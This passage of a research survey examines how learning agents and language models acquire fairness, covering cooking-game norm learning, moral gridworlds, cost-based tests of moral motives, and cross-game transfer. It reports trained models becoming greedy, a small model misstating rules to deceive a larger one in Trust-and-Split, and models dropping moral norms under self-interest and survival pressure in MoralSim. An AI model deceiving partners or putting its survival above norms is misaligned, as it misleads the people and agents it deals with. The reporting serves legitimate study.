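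The same distinction applies to fairness. An agent can learn that a group gives away about one onion in six, and use this to predict its members' behaviour, without treating one in six as the right amount. The agents in the cooking game don't make this distinction, because they adopt whatever reward best explains the group's behaviour as their own.

There are still good arguments for learning from behaviour. People would struggle to say how much weight they give a stranger's welfare, and children learn many of their culture's standards by watching. Oliveira and colleagues add that an agent could keep learning as a culture changes, and that people could inspect the values it assigns to recognisable features, such as the other cook having an onion.

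But a group's average behaviour may not be anyone's standard. Suppose that half of a community always shares and the other half never does, because they disagree about what is fair. An agent trained on all of them would learn to share half the time, which both halves would consider wrong. This is a practical concern because participants in the cooking game varied widely. The researcher also chooses how to group people. Men and women differed more than the two cultural groups did, so the same method could have produced a "male" agent and a "female" agent that differed more than the two cultural agents.

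People also fall short of their own standards. Passengers who dodge fares may still think everyone should pay, and an observer who recorded only their journeys would miss this. Evidence of a norm comes partly from what people criticise and punish, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned from this kind of evidence. In the cooking game, nobody could punish a cook who kept all the onions, so the recordings show how much people tended to share but not whether they would have disapproved of sharing less.

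An agent may also be wrong to assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the most efficient way to do a task is generally not the best way to teach it. A parent who wants to teach a child to share may share more than usual while the child is watching. An agent that took this for ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much the parent normally shares, though its estimate might be closer to what the parent thinks is right.

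The hardest case is a community whose ordinary behaviour is unfair. In a University of Washington (2025) press release, Rajesh Rao, senior author of the cooking study, argues against hard-coding universal values into AI systems because each culture has its own. Yet he and his colleagues recognise that an agent could learn a group's prejudices as well as its generosity, and they suggest filters to block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to a society's principles. Such a filter needs a standard that doesn't come from the recordings, because one that learned what counts as discrimination from a group that routinely discriminated would let discrimination through.

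## How could one tell whether an agent is fair for the right reason?

The behavior of people or agents rarely shows why they act as they do. A proposer might split evenly because its reward includes a guilt term or because its partner refuses anything less. In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas proposed moral gridworlds, a way to train agents to value fairness itself. Three years later, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried out a test for distinguishing moral motives from other ones.

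### Haas's moral gridworlds

Haas proposed a series of gridworlds in which agents would learn to respond to moral considerations. The one she worked out in some detail is a version of the Ultimatum Game with an indefinite number of rounds. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020), she describes the agent's task as learning to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a thesis chapter on machine ethics, adds that the agent should come to assign value to certain moral actions and states of affairs as well as to money.

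This was a design and not an experiment. Haas trained no agents, so there are no results to weigh.

Haas prefers learned values to written rules mainly because of how she thinks the human mind works. The philosopher Joshua May cited evidence that people consider consequences and personal harm in moral judgements, and concluded that they reason from rules. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* (2019), Haas replies that general-purpose valuation could explain the same evidence. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, she argues that the mind assigns value to abstract things like equality and justice as well as to food and fire. If moral judgement works this way, a program that learns values from reward resembles it more closely than one that looks up rules.

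Fixed rules also have practical drawbacks. Two sensible rules can conflict, as in the thesis chapter's example of a drone that can stop only one of two missiles but is required to protect both targets. Fixed rules also can't adapt when standards change. A rule of always offering half, for example, would be out of place among the players in Güth and Kocher's survey who had bid for their roles. But designers can sometimes prove that a program will stay within its written rules. Learned values are harder to inspect, so a designer who relies on them needs another way to find out what the agent has learned.

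Haas's design also allows for multi-objective reinforcement learning, with money and fairness as separate goals. She notes that this would suit a researcher who wanted to add a third, such as honesty. In the thesis chapter's example, moral considerations share one score, so the credit for giving someone a present can cancel the penalty for stealing it. The chapter also describes a method that puts the moral goals first and lets the agent pursue its own gain only among the policies that do best on those goals. A proposer trained that way to value even splits would never give them up for money. Zhang and colleagues later built something close to Haas's design, but they used a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in payoff can outweigh the fairness reward.

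Haas argues that psychologists can use the principles of reinforcement learning to study how people make moral judgements. She also thinks the approach makes it easier than people had assumed to solve AI's "translation problem", which is how to put human norms and values into a form that a machine can use. She expects the approach to help produce systems that pass the Moral Turing Test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral responses from a person's.

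A selfish proposer could do well on a test with its usual partners if they refuse low offers. Passing would show that the agent behaves acceptably with those partners, but not what it would do with others.

### Helping as the cost rises

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) starts with a person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. It cites evidence that people consider this morally worse than not volunteering at all. You could ask the volunteer about their motives, but they might lie or not know. You could also send the date to work somewhere else, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer keeps coming.

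The idea of demanding more and more of a helper comes from research on animals. In some experiments, an animal has to press a lever 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the point where it gives up measures its motivation. Mao and colleagues suggest testing help in the same way, since someone who helps for moral reasons should be less deterred as the demands grow. Even a committed volunteer will stop at some point, so the test compares individuals and has no pass mark.

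Some people and many machines persist at everything regardless of cost, so persistence in helping isn't enough to show that an agent is more moral. Mao and colleagues therefore set two conditions for calling one individual's behaviour more moral than another's. The individual's helping must be less sensitive to rising costs than the other's, and the individual must still respond normally to costs when doing something morally neutral. The test uses only behaviour, so in principle researchers could apply it to both people and machines.

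#### The fruit gatherers

The test took place in a gridworld where two agents, one tall and one short, gather red and yellow fruit from trees and shrubs. The set-up resembles experiments in which toddlers could leave a fun toy to fetch something for an adult.

The tall agent can reach all the fruit and gets the same reward for either colour, but it can't see which colour a fruit is. The short agent can see the colours but can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed only 30% of the time. It therefore needs help and has to show the tall agent which fruit to pick. Mao and colleagues count a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

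The researchers made helping take longer by putting a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. Nothing grows there, so a tall agent that crosses it to help loses time it could have spent eating. The agents trained with no desert and with deserts 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 cells wide. The test used even widths from 0 to 20, including some between the training widths and some larger than any of them.

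The agents' networks stopped changing after training, but they had a memory that let an agent adjust to a new desert at test time. Someone who has played many versions of a game can similarly adapt to a new version without relearning the game. Without this ability, an agent would only repeat what it had learned, and its response to cost would show little about whether it was fair for the right reason.

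The short agent's reward was just its payoff. The tall agent's reward also included a guilt term, taken from the smoothed inequity reward of Hughes and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues used without the envy term. They trained three tall agents, with guilt weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent with a weight of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5 as the desert widened, and the agent with 0.25 stopped helping once the cost rose.

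#### Why they draw no conclusion

These results concern only the first criterion. Mao and colleagues didn't test how the agents respond to costs in a morally neutral task, so they conclude nothing about the agents' moral cognition. The first agent might just be inflexible. They even suspect that the tall agent would behave the same way if they removed the short agent, which would make everything the tall agent did morally neutral.

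The evidence for the first criterion is also weak. There was only one agent at each of the three weights, so even if guilt made no difference, the agents would have ranked in the expected order by chance one time in six.

The desert may not have been an equal sacrifice for the three agents either. By the calculation used earlier for Hughes and colleagues' agents, an agent that is ahead loses about 30 points per fruit it eats if its guilt weight is 0.75, and about 10 even if the weight is 0.25. If a fruit is worth 1 point, eating it lowers the agent's total reward, so a long walk with nothing to eat is hardly a sacrifice. The agent could also narrow the gap by eating less and not helping at all, which the third agent may have done. Mao and colleagues report how often the tall agents helped, but not how much they ate, so we can't check.

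### A moral motive or a larger coefficient?

Even a clean result would leave open what the persistence means. Suppose that helping costs an agent c points, gives its partner b points, and leaves the agent still ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's original formula, without smoothing, the agent loses c but the gap shrinks by b + c, so helping raises its reward if

$$c < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,b$$

If the help is worth 1 point to the partner, the agent stops helping when its own loss reaches 3 points with β = 0.75, 1 point with β = 0.5, and a third of a point with β = 0.25. Because of the smoothing, these aren't predictions for the fruit gatherers. But they show that the point where an agent stops helping can follow entirely from the β the researcher chose.

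Haas's work on valuation suggests a reply. If people's moral judgement also consists of assigning and weighing values, then a moral motive is a kind of coefficient, and having one doesn't count against the agent. This is reasonable, but the test measures only the coefficient's size, and whether a motive is moral also depends on what the coefficient applies to. A volunteer who is desperate to impress a date may put up with longer shifts than one who is mildly concerned about the charity, and the first volunteer would score higher on the test.

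For the fruit gatherers, we know that the coefficient applies to a gap in earnings. A researcher who didn't know this could test for it by giving the short agent a large supply of fruit, which would put it ahead, and then making it need help to get one more. An agent with only a guilt term would gain nothing by helping, but one with a term for its partner's total payoff would still gain. Making the desert wider might not distinguish these two agents.

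### A proposer whose partner can no longer refuse

Taking away the responder's power to refuse turns the Ultimatum Game into the Dictator Game and removes a selfish reason for the proposer to be fair. A proposer that was fair only for strategic reasons should then start keeping more, though this may take a long time.

Suppose a proposer divides 10 with a responder and can offer only 1 or 5. The responder always refuses 1. The proposer's reward is its own payoff, and it learns from counts of accepted and refused offers, like the proposers of Nobandegani and colleagues. After many rounds, the responder has refused ten offers of 1 and accepted thousands of offers of 5. The responder then loses the power to refuse.

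The proposer will offer 1 again only if its random guess at the chance of acceptance is above 5/9, since 9 × 5/9 = 5. After ten refusals and no acceptances, the probability of such a guess is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{11} \approx 0.00013$$

or about once in 7,500 rounds. When it does try, the offer succeeds, and the next attempt comes after about 1,000 rounds and the one after that after about 270. For thousands of rounds, then, a completely selfish proposer looks fair even though it has nothing to fear. If the researchers freeze its counts before the test, it will go on offering half almost every time. Continuing to offer half is evidence of a different motive only if the agent has had a real chance to learn that it can keep more. One solution is to train it with both kinds of partner and show it which kind it has, much as Mao and colleagues trained their agents with deserts of different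 widths.

Now suppose two proposers both know the responder can't refuse. One has a guilt weight of 0.75 and no envy. The other is selfish, but an onlooker will fine it 6 if it offers 1. Both still offer half. A researcher then runs the cost test by charging a fee for making an even split. For the neutral behaviour, the proposer has two equivalent buttons for submitting an offer, and the researcher charges a fee for the one it normally uses.

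| | Guilty proposer | Selfish proposer facing a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for offering 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward for offering 1 | 9 − 0.75 × 8 = 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Fee above which it stops offering 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fee above which it changes buttons | 0 | 0 |
| Offer after the onlooker leaves (no fee) | 5 | 1 |

The two proposers respond identically to every fee, so Mao and colleagues' criteria can't separate them. The selfish one would even count as behaving more morally than a proposer with a guilt weight of 0.6, which stops offering half at a fee of 0.8. The selfish proposer satisfies both criteria because it has a strong incentive to be fair and no incentive to press a particular button.

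They differ only in the last row. Sending the onlooker away is like sending the volunteer's date to another charity, a test that Mao and colleagues also suggest in their example but didn't try with their agents. Removing the selfish reasons for fairness one at a time is therefore more informative than increasing what the agent must give up to be fair.

### Can behaviour alone settle the question?

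A researcher can remove only the incentives they have thought of. Even after they remove the responder's veto and the onlooker, a proposer might still offer half because generous proposers got better partners during training. More tests can rule out explanations like this one, but no finite set of tests can rule out all of them. The same is true when we explain other people's behavior, and we still find some explanations much more likely than others.

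Researchers can more easily tell why a small learning agent acts fairly, because they can inspect how it works. They wrote the reward, and in a Q-learning agent, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, they can read the value estimates that produced a choice. Mao and colleagues rely on behaviour instead, because the networks in most modern agents are too hard to interpret.

That advantage also makes small agents useful for checking a behavioural test before applying it to a system whose motives are unknown. Mao and colleagues' test correctly ranked three agents with known guilt weights, which is encouraging. A harder check would include a selfish agent that earns a large reward for each fruit it hands over. If that agent helped as persistently as the one with the highest guilt weight, the test would be measuring how strong an agent's incentive to help is, regardless of whether it comes from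 guilt or from the reward.

Another approach is to build the agent so that reasons determine its choices. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent that learns from a moral judge's guidance. In one test, the agent rescued fewer people in the version of its world where drowning was more likely. The paper argues that this doesn't necessarily mean the agent acted less ethically, because total reward is the wrong measure for an agent meant to act on justifiable reasons. It instead evaluates what the agent does in moral dilemmas and whether this follows the judge's guidance. This is the right thing to measure, but the evaluation relies on the judge's view of what the reasons are.

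### Recent tests of moral competence

Since 2025, most work on this question has been about large language models, which have no simple reward that a researcher can read. Haas co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* on how to test them. One co-author was May, whose account of moral judgement she had disputed in 2019. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A selfish proposer that offers half shows moral performance but lacks moral competence.

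The *Nature* paper identifies several obstacles. Language models have been trained on most published moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may be an imitation. Their answers can also change, or even reverse, when a multiple-choice question becomes an open one. And morality depends on many features of a situation at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you're planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The paper recommends changing relevant and irrelevant details one at a time to see which ones affect the answer.

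This would also improve the test for proposers. A partner's existing wealth may affect what is fair, while the power to refuse arguably affects only how little a proposer can safely offer. Suppose that the responder can't refuse and has 8 points from elsewhere. The guilty proposer in the table will now offer 1, since both players then end up with 9. A proposer that offers half out of habit will still offer half. The fair-minded agent gives less here, so a test that looked only for persistent generosity would pick the wrong agent.

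Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also object that most tests use ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features, so a model doesn't have to notice them itself. They add that the tests rarely check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that evaluations focus too much on whether a model's judgements match people's. *MoReBench* (2025) examines the intermediate reasoning that some models write out as they reach a decision, although it describes those records as only partially transparent.

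*Position* (2026) adds that most tests measure what a model values and neglect whether it can work out what those values require. In the fruit-gathering example, a tall agent with a strong guilt term still can't help the short agent until it has learned which fruit the short agent can digest. If it never helps because it hasn't learned this, an observer might wrongly blame its motives.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test whether a model's choices are coherent, without judging which answers are right. In one of their three scenarios, a model monitors an industrial plant with a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act immediately. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario that differ only in wording, and raised the stakes in five steps, in this case from a contained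 leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. A coherent model should make the same choice whatever the wording. As the stakes rise, it may change its choice, but it shouldn't change back. It should also choose consistently when it faces the same situation again, and take any permitted option that everyone involved prefers.

None of the nine leading models tested was coherent across all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a particular action by as much as 99 percentage points. This is a serious problem for any test of motives based on rising costs, because a change in the model's behaviour could come from the wording rather than the cost.

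Coherence is only a minimum requirement, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge. The selfish proposer facing a fine easily meets it, because it makes the same offer every time, switches once as the fee rises, and would accept any option that was better for everyone, including itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a much stronger standard, which reserves moral competence for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models don't meet it.

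## Does what is learned in one game carry over to others?

Language models carry over some of what they learn in one game to others, but most tests so far have used new opponents or games very similar to the training game. Language models that learned to cooperate in one dilemma also tended to cooperate in several others, though they may partly have learned which position in the payoff table to choose. A Q-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table has almost nothing to carry over.

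### Why a table of estimates can't transfer

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the state is what both players did in the last round, the agent's table has four rows and two columns. Everything the agent has learned is in those eight numbers, and the table doesn't record the payoffs that produced them. A selfish agent that learned to defect would therefore keep defecting in a Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating, until new experience overwrote the old estimates. If the new game is about dividing a sum of money, the table has no rows or columns for it.

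A neural network can handle new situations that resemble its training. Similarly, the rewards that Oliveira and colleagues inferred from people kept their order in new kitchen layouts. But a gridworld network takes a grid as input and can only choose among moves in that grid.

Because a language model reads and writes text, the same network can play any game that someone can describe. The description includes the payoffs, so the model can in principle respond immediately when they change. It has also learned from a huge amount of writing about sharing, promises and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Training on one prompt changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt, so habits, whether selfish or generous, can spread well beyond the game in which the model learned them.

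### Moral rewards in three dilemmas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave Q-learning agents rewards based on moral theories. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Writing x_i for the agent's own payoff and x_j for its partner's, the rewards are:

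| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | $x_i$ |
| Utilitarian | $x_i + x_j$ |
| Deontological (rule-based) | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert}{x_i + x_j}$ |
| Virtue: kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: mixed | half equality and half kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1 |

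Each pair played 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The agents chose at random at first and gradually stopped exploring. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every pairing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated. They did well with each other, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run.

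The utilitarian agent cooperates even with a defector because doing so raises the total from 4 to 5. Its partner gets most of the 5, but the split doesn't affect the agent's reward. The deontological agent also cooperates with defectors, although its rule doesn't require it to. Once its partner has defected, its reward is 0 whatever it does, and since all its estimates start at 0, the two actions stay tied. The program probably picked cooperation whenever there was a tie.

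The equality agent was the least cooperative of the moral agents. It always ended up in mutual defection with a selfish partner, and in half of the runs with another equality agent. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning and found that the agent moved towards full cooperation in longer runs. This convincingly explains the exploitation, which lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0.4. It's less convincing for two equality agents that both defect, because they already get the full reward of 1. The formula gives equally bad outcomes the same reward as equally good ones, much as Zhang and colleagues' model counted a failed deal as fair.

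The other two games were easier for selfish agents. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative agents in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, it did so in over 55%. The four cooperative agents never exploited anyone in any game.

Tennant and colleagues used the same reward formulas in all three games, but every agent learned each game from an empty table. A designer can therefore reuse the formulas, but the agent has to relearn the behaviour for each game. In a later study of larger mixed groups, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), some types of moral agent also steered selfish agents towards cooperation.

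### Training a language model on one dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of well-rewarded answers in small steps.

The training prompt describes a Prisoner's Dilemma without naming it. It contains a table of payoffs for two options called "action1" and "action2", both players' last moves, and a question about which action would earn the highest possible score. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. The model gets a penalty for answering with anything other than the name of one action. Its opponent is either another learning model or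 a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

The researchers compared several rewards: the game's points, a utilitarian reward (the sum of both players' points), a deontological penalty for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated, and the game's points plus that penalty. They ran each version with five random seeds.

When the model was trained on points alone against tit-for-tat, it learned to defect nearly 100% of the time. This is a poor strategy in the long run, because constant defection earns 1 point a round against tit-for-tat, while constant cooperation earns 3. The training apparently rewarded the model mainly for points in the current round. Like the Q-learners in *Decoding fairness* that gave little weight to future rewards, the model did not learn that its partner would respond to its moves.

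#### Unlearning selfish play

Tennant and colleagues also trained models first on points and then on a moral reward. The models unlearned much of their selfish strategy, although the switch to the utilitarian reward made their behaviour unstable for a while.

The two moral rewards probably have different lasting effects. In this version of the game, cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so the utilitarian reward discourages defection after every history. The deontological penalty applies only if the partner has just cooperated. If the partner has just defected, an agent that already tends to defect gets no reward for changing and can keep defecting.

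A later test fits this explanation. Its prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last move but gave no payoffs. Models whose training had switched from points to the deontological reward were more likely than chance to answer defection with defection, while those switched to the utilitarian reward were more likely than chance to answer cooperation with cooperation. A designer who wants to remove a selfish habit with a rule therefore has to check the situations the rule doesn't cover.

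#### Four other games

The trained models then played four more games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The table gives the two players' combined points in each game. "Cooperate" is only the label for the first action, and in some of these games it isn't the helpful choice.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
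| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Tennant and colleagues found that some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. But a model that had only learned to pick the first action would look like a perfect utilitarian in the Stag Hunt and a reasonable one in Chicken. Defective Coordination is a better test, because two players who both pick the first action get 2 points in total, out of a possible 8. A deontological model would also fail there if it applied its rule to the action's label, since it would refuse to "defect" even though defecting would benefit its partner.

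Other checks suggest that the models had learned something about labels and positions. When Tennant and colleagues restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating, so it appeared very moral and the morally trained models appeared worse. When they instead kept the new names and reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models still tended to choose the action in the bottom row and again looked more cooperative than the moral ones. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

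It's also hard to say how much the training improved on the original model. Before training, Gemma2-2b-it rarely gave a valid answer to these prompts, even when they included an instruction to care about a particular moral value, so there is no useful measure of how often it would have cooperated.

#### The same dilemma in other words

Three further prompts described a Prisoner's Dilemma differently. One gave the payoffs in sentences and called the opponent a friend. Another gave no payoffs and asked whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean it alone. The last named the Prisoner's Dilemma and told the model to assume the usual payoffs.

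The models behaved much the same when the payoffs were in sentences instead of a table. In the other two versions their choices were closer to random, although models trained on points still leaned towards defection and models trained on either moral reward leaned towards cooperation. These leanings are the best evidence in the study that some of the learning wasn't tied to the position of a number in a table. The evidence is rather weak, though, because the effect of training faded when the models were tested on sharing the housework, which is closer to everyday moral life than anything else in the tests.

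Researchers can also teach a model by example. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used economic formulas to work out what a selfish player and a moral player would choose in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to copy one or the other. The formulas make the intended values explicit, but a model trained on examples from a single game could still learn the same sort of shortcut.

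### New opponents in the same game

Other researchers have kept the game fixed and changed the opponent. This is an easier kind of transfer, but it matters for fairness because an agent that is generous to one partner may exploit another.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three dilemmas: a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels and two games about dividing items. When each model learned only from its own payoff, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games, including some that had started out fairly cooperative. So the human norms a model picks up from text don't prevent this kind of training from making it greedy.

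Trust-and-Split is the most interesting of their games for studying fairness. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange a message and then state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

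Two greedy players both ask for all ten coins and get five each, which earns them an average of 27.5 points a round. Both would average 50 if the winner of each round took all the coins, because each wins equally often, but this requires them to be honest about their hands.

Piche and colleagues trained some agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes what counts as a good action. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment instead uses

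$$A_t^{\text{own}} + c\,A_t^{\text{partner}} \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{own}}$$

where c sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. This tends to produce reciprocity, although the agent's only underlying goal is its own payoff. The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were as follows:

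| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of both payoffs | Same type | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum of both payoffs | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same type | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum of both payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

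Like the utilitarian Q-learners, the agents trained on the sum work very well with each other but are easy to exploit. The reciprocal agents lose little to greedy ones, but they also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators. They give less to a partner that can't defend itself than to one that can, as you would expect if their fairness is strategic.

In another experiment, a small model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, it learned to claim more coins and sometimes to misstate the rules, for example by writing that scissors beat rock. The larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of model learned to cooperate.

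Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so we can't tell from these results whether reciprocity learned in one would appear in another. Discouragingly, untrained models that the researchers prompted to reciprocate played something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the two games about dividing items. The training method doesn't always work either. Two of eight runs with Qwen still turned greedy, and all three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text with the same settings.

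#### Learning to haggle

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 to negotiate the price of consumer goods. The buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If the maximum is 100 and the minimum is 60, they have 40 units of gain to share, and a price of 90 gives the seller 30 of them, or 75%.

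The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. They then learned by reinforcement against GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues tested each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had never met in training:

| Stage | Smaller model's share as buyer (GPT-4.1 / o3-mini) | Larger model's deal rate as seller (GPT-4.1 / o3-mini) |
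|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% / 11.2% | 97.3% / 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% / 36.1% | 49.3% / 41.0% |
| After reinforcement | 20.4% / 11.6% | 99.0% / 95.5% |

The shares cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The models learned through imitation to hold out for better terms, and they also did this against the new opponent. Reinforcement learning then largely undid this behavior against both opponents.

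Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. Apart from points for valid and consistent moves, the model earned its share of the gains if it made a deal and nothing if it didn't. A model facing a final offer of 10% of the gains therefore earns 0.1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, like a selfish responder in the Ultimatum Game. A deal at a loss also earned 0, the same as walking away. The effect of this fault carried over to o3-mini, an opponent that had played no part in training. When no price could benefit both sides, the smaller model as seller made loss-making deals with o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement.

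A model that learns through reinforcement to hold out for better terms can also do so against a stronger opponent. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters faced GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it hadn't met before. The buyer scored 0.408, compared with −0.274 for the same model without training and 0.182 for GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role. It also closed 75% of deals, up from 60.5%. But the skill consists of getting better terms for oneself, so an agent that has learned it may leave its next partner with less.

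### Models without game training

Most language models in use have had no specific training on these games. If general training had given them a stable sense of fairness, they should behave similarly when a game changes in ways that don't affect what is fair.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested this with a set of simulations called MoralSim. Models repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. The games were set in situations where cooperation was the moral norm but not in the player's self-interest. The simulations varied the moral context, the opponent's behaviour and whether the model's survival was at risk. The models often failed to act morally when doing so went against their self-interest, even though the moral context was explicit.

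*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier studies in which changing the story around a game, but not the payoffs, dramatically changed a model's strategy. This can be reasonable, since people also think that different rules apply to friends and business rivals, and a model that ignored the difference would miss something relevant. But a researcher can't infer a model's general attitude to fairness from one version of one game.

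Bergemann and colleagues also had five models released in 2025 negotiate with each other and with themselves, 15,000 times in total. Averaged over all opponents, the results for negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides were:

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% |
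| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3, got 35.1% as a buyer and 49.6% as a seller. Every model did better as a seller, partly because the seller names the first price. The most successful model, o3, typically opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals, so its quick concessions didn't even help it reach agreement.

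These figures measure bargaining skill more than generosity, because the prompt told every model to maximise its own gain and suggested tactics such as an extreme opening offer. A model that ended up with 24% was probably trying to get more.

Still, the tournament shows the risk of judging fairness from one pairing. When DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 48.5% and the seller 51.5%. When it sold to o3, it kept only 38.2%. The nearly even split in the first pairing could have come from two equally matched bargainers rather than a preference for equal shares.

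### Would separate rewards help?

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* treats transfer as part of being a moral agent. On this view, a virtue such as fairness is a habit that lasts when partners, incentives or surroundings change, so an agent that shares only in its training game has followed a reward without acquiring a virtue.

The paper mainly criticizes existing work for combining several moral considerations into a single reward. This hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to increase the reward without doing what it was meant to represent.

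Tennant and colleagues' mixed agent, which is rewarded for both equality and kindness, is a good example. Suppose its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects. Cooperating then scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting scores 1 for equality and 0 for kindness. With equal weights, cooperating gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and defecting gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent cooperates and its partner exploits it. In the simulations, Tennant and colleagues couldn't distinguish this agent from one that valued only kindness. By the same calculation, the agent should start to defect once the weight on equality passes 0.625. A researcher who saw only the combined score of 0.7 wouldn't know that the two virtues conflicted or how close the agent was to defecting.

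The proposed remedy begins with a separate reward for each virtue, as in the multi-objective Q-learning of Zhang and colleagues. Agents would also learn from watching others who behave well, even if imperfectly. A further idea is to give the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and penalise it for departing from it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

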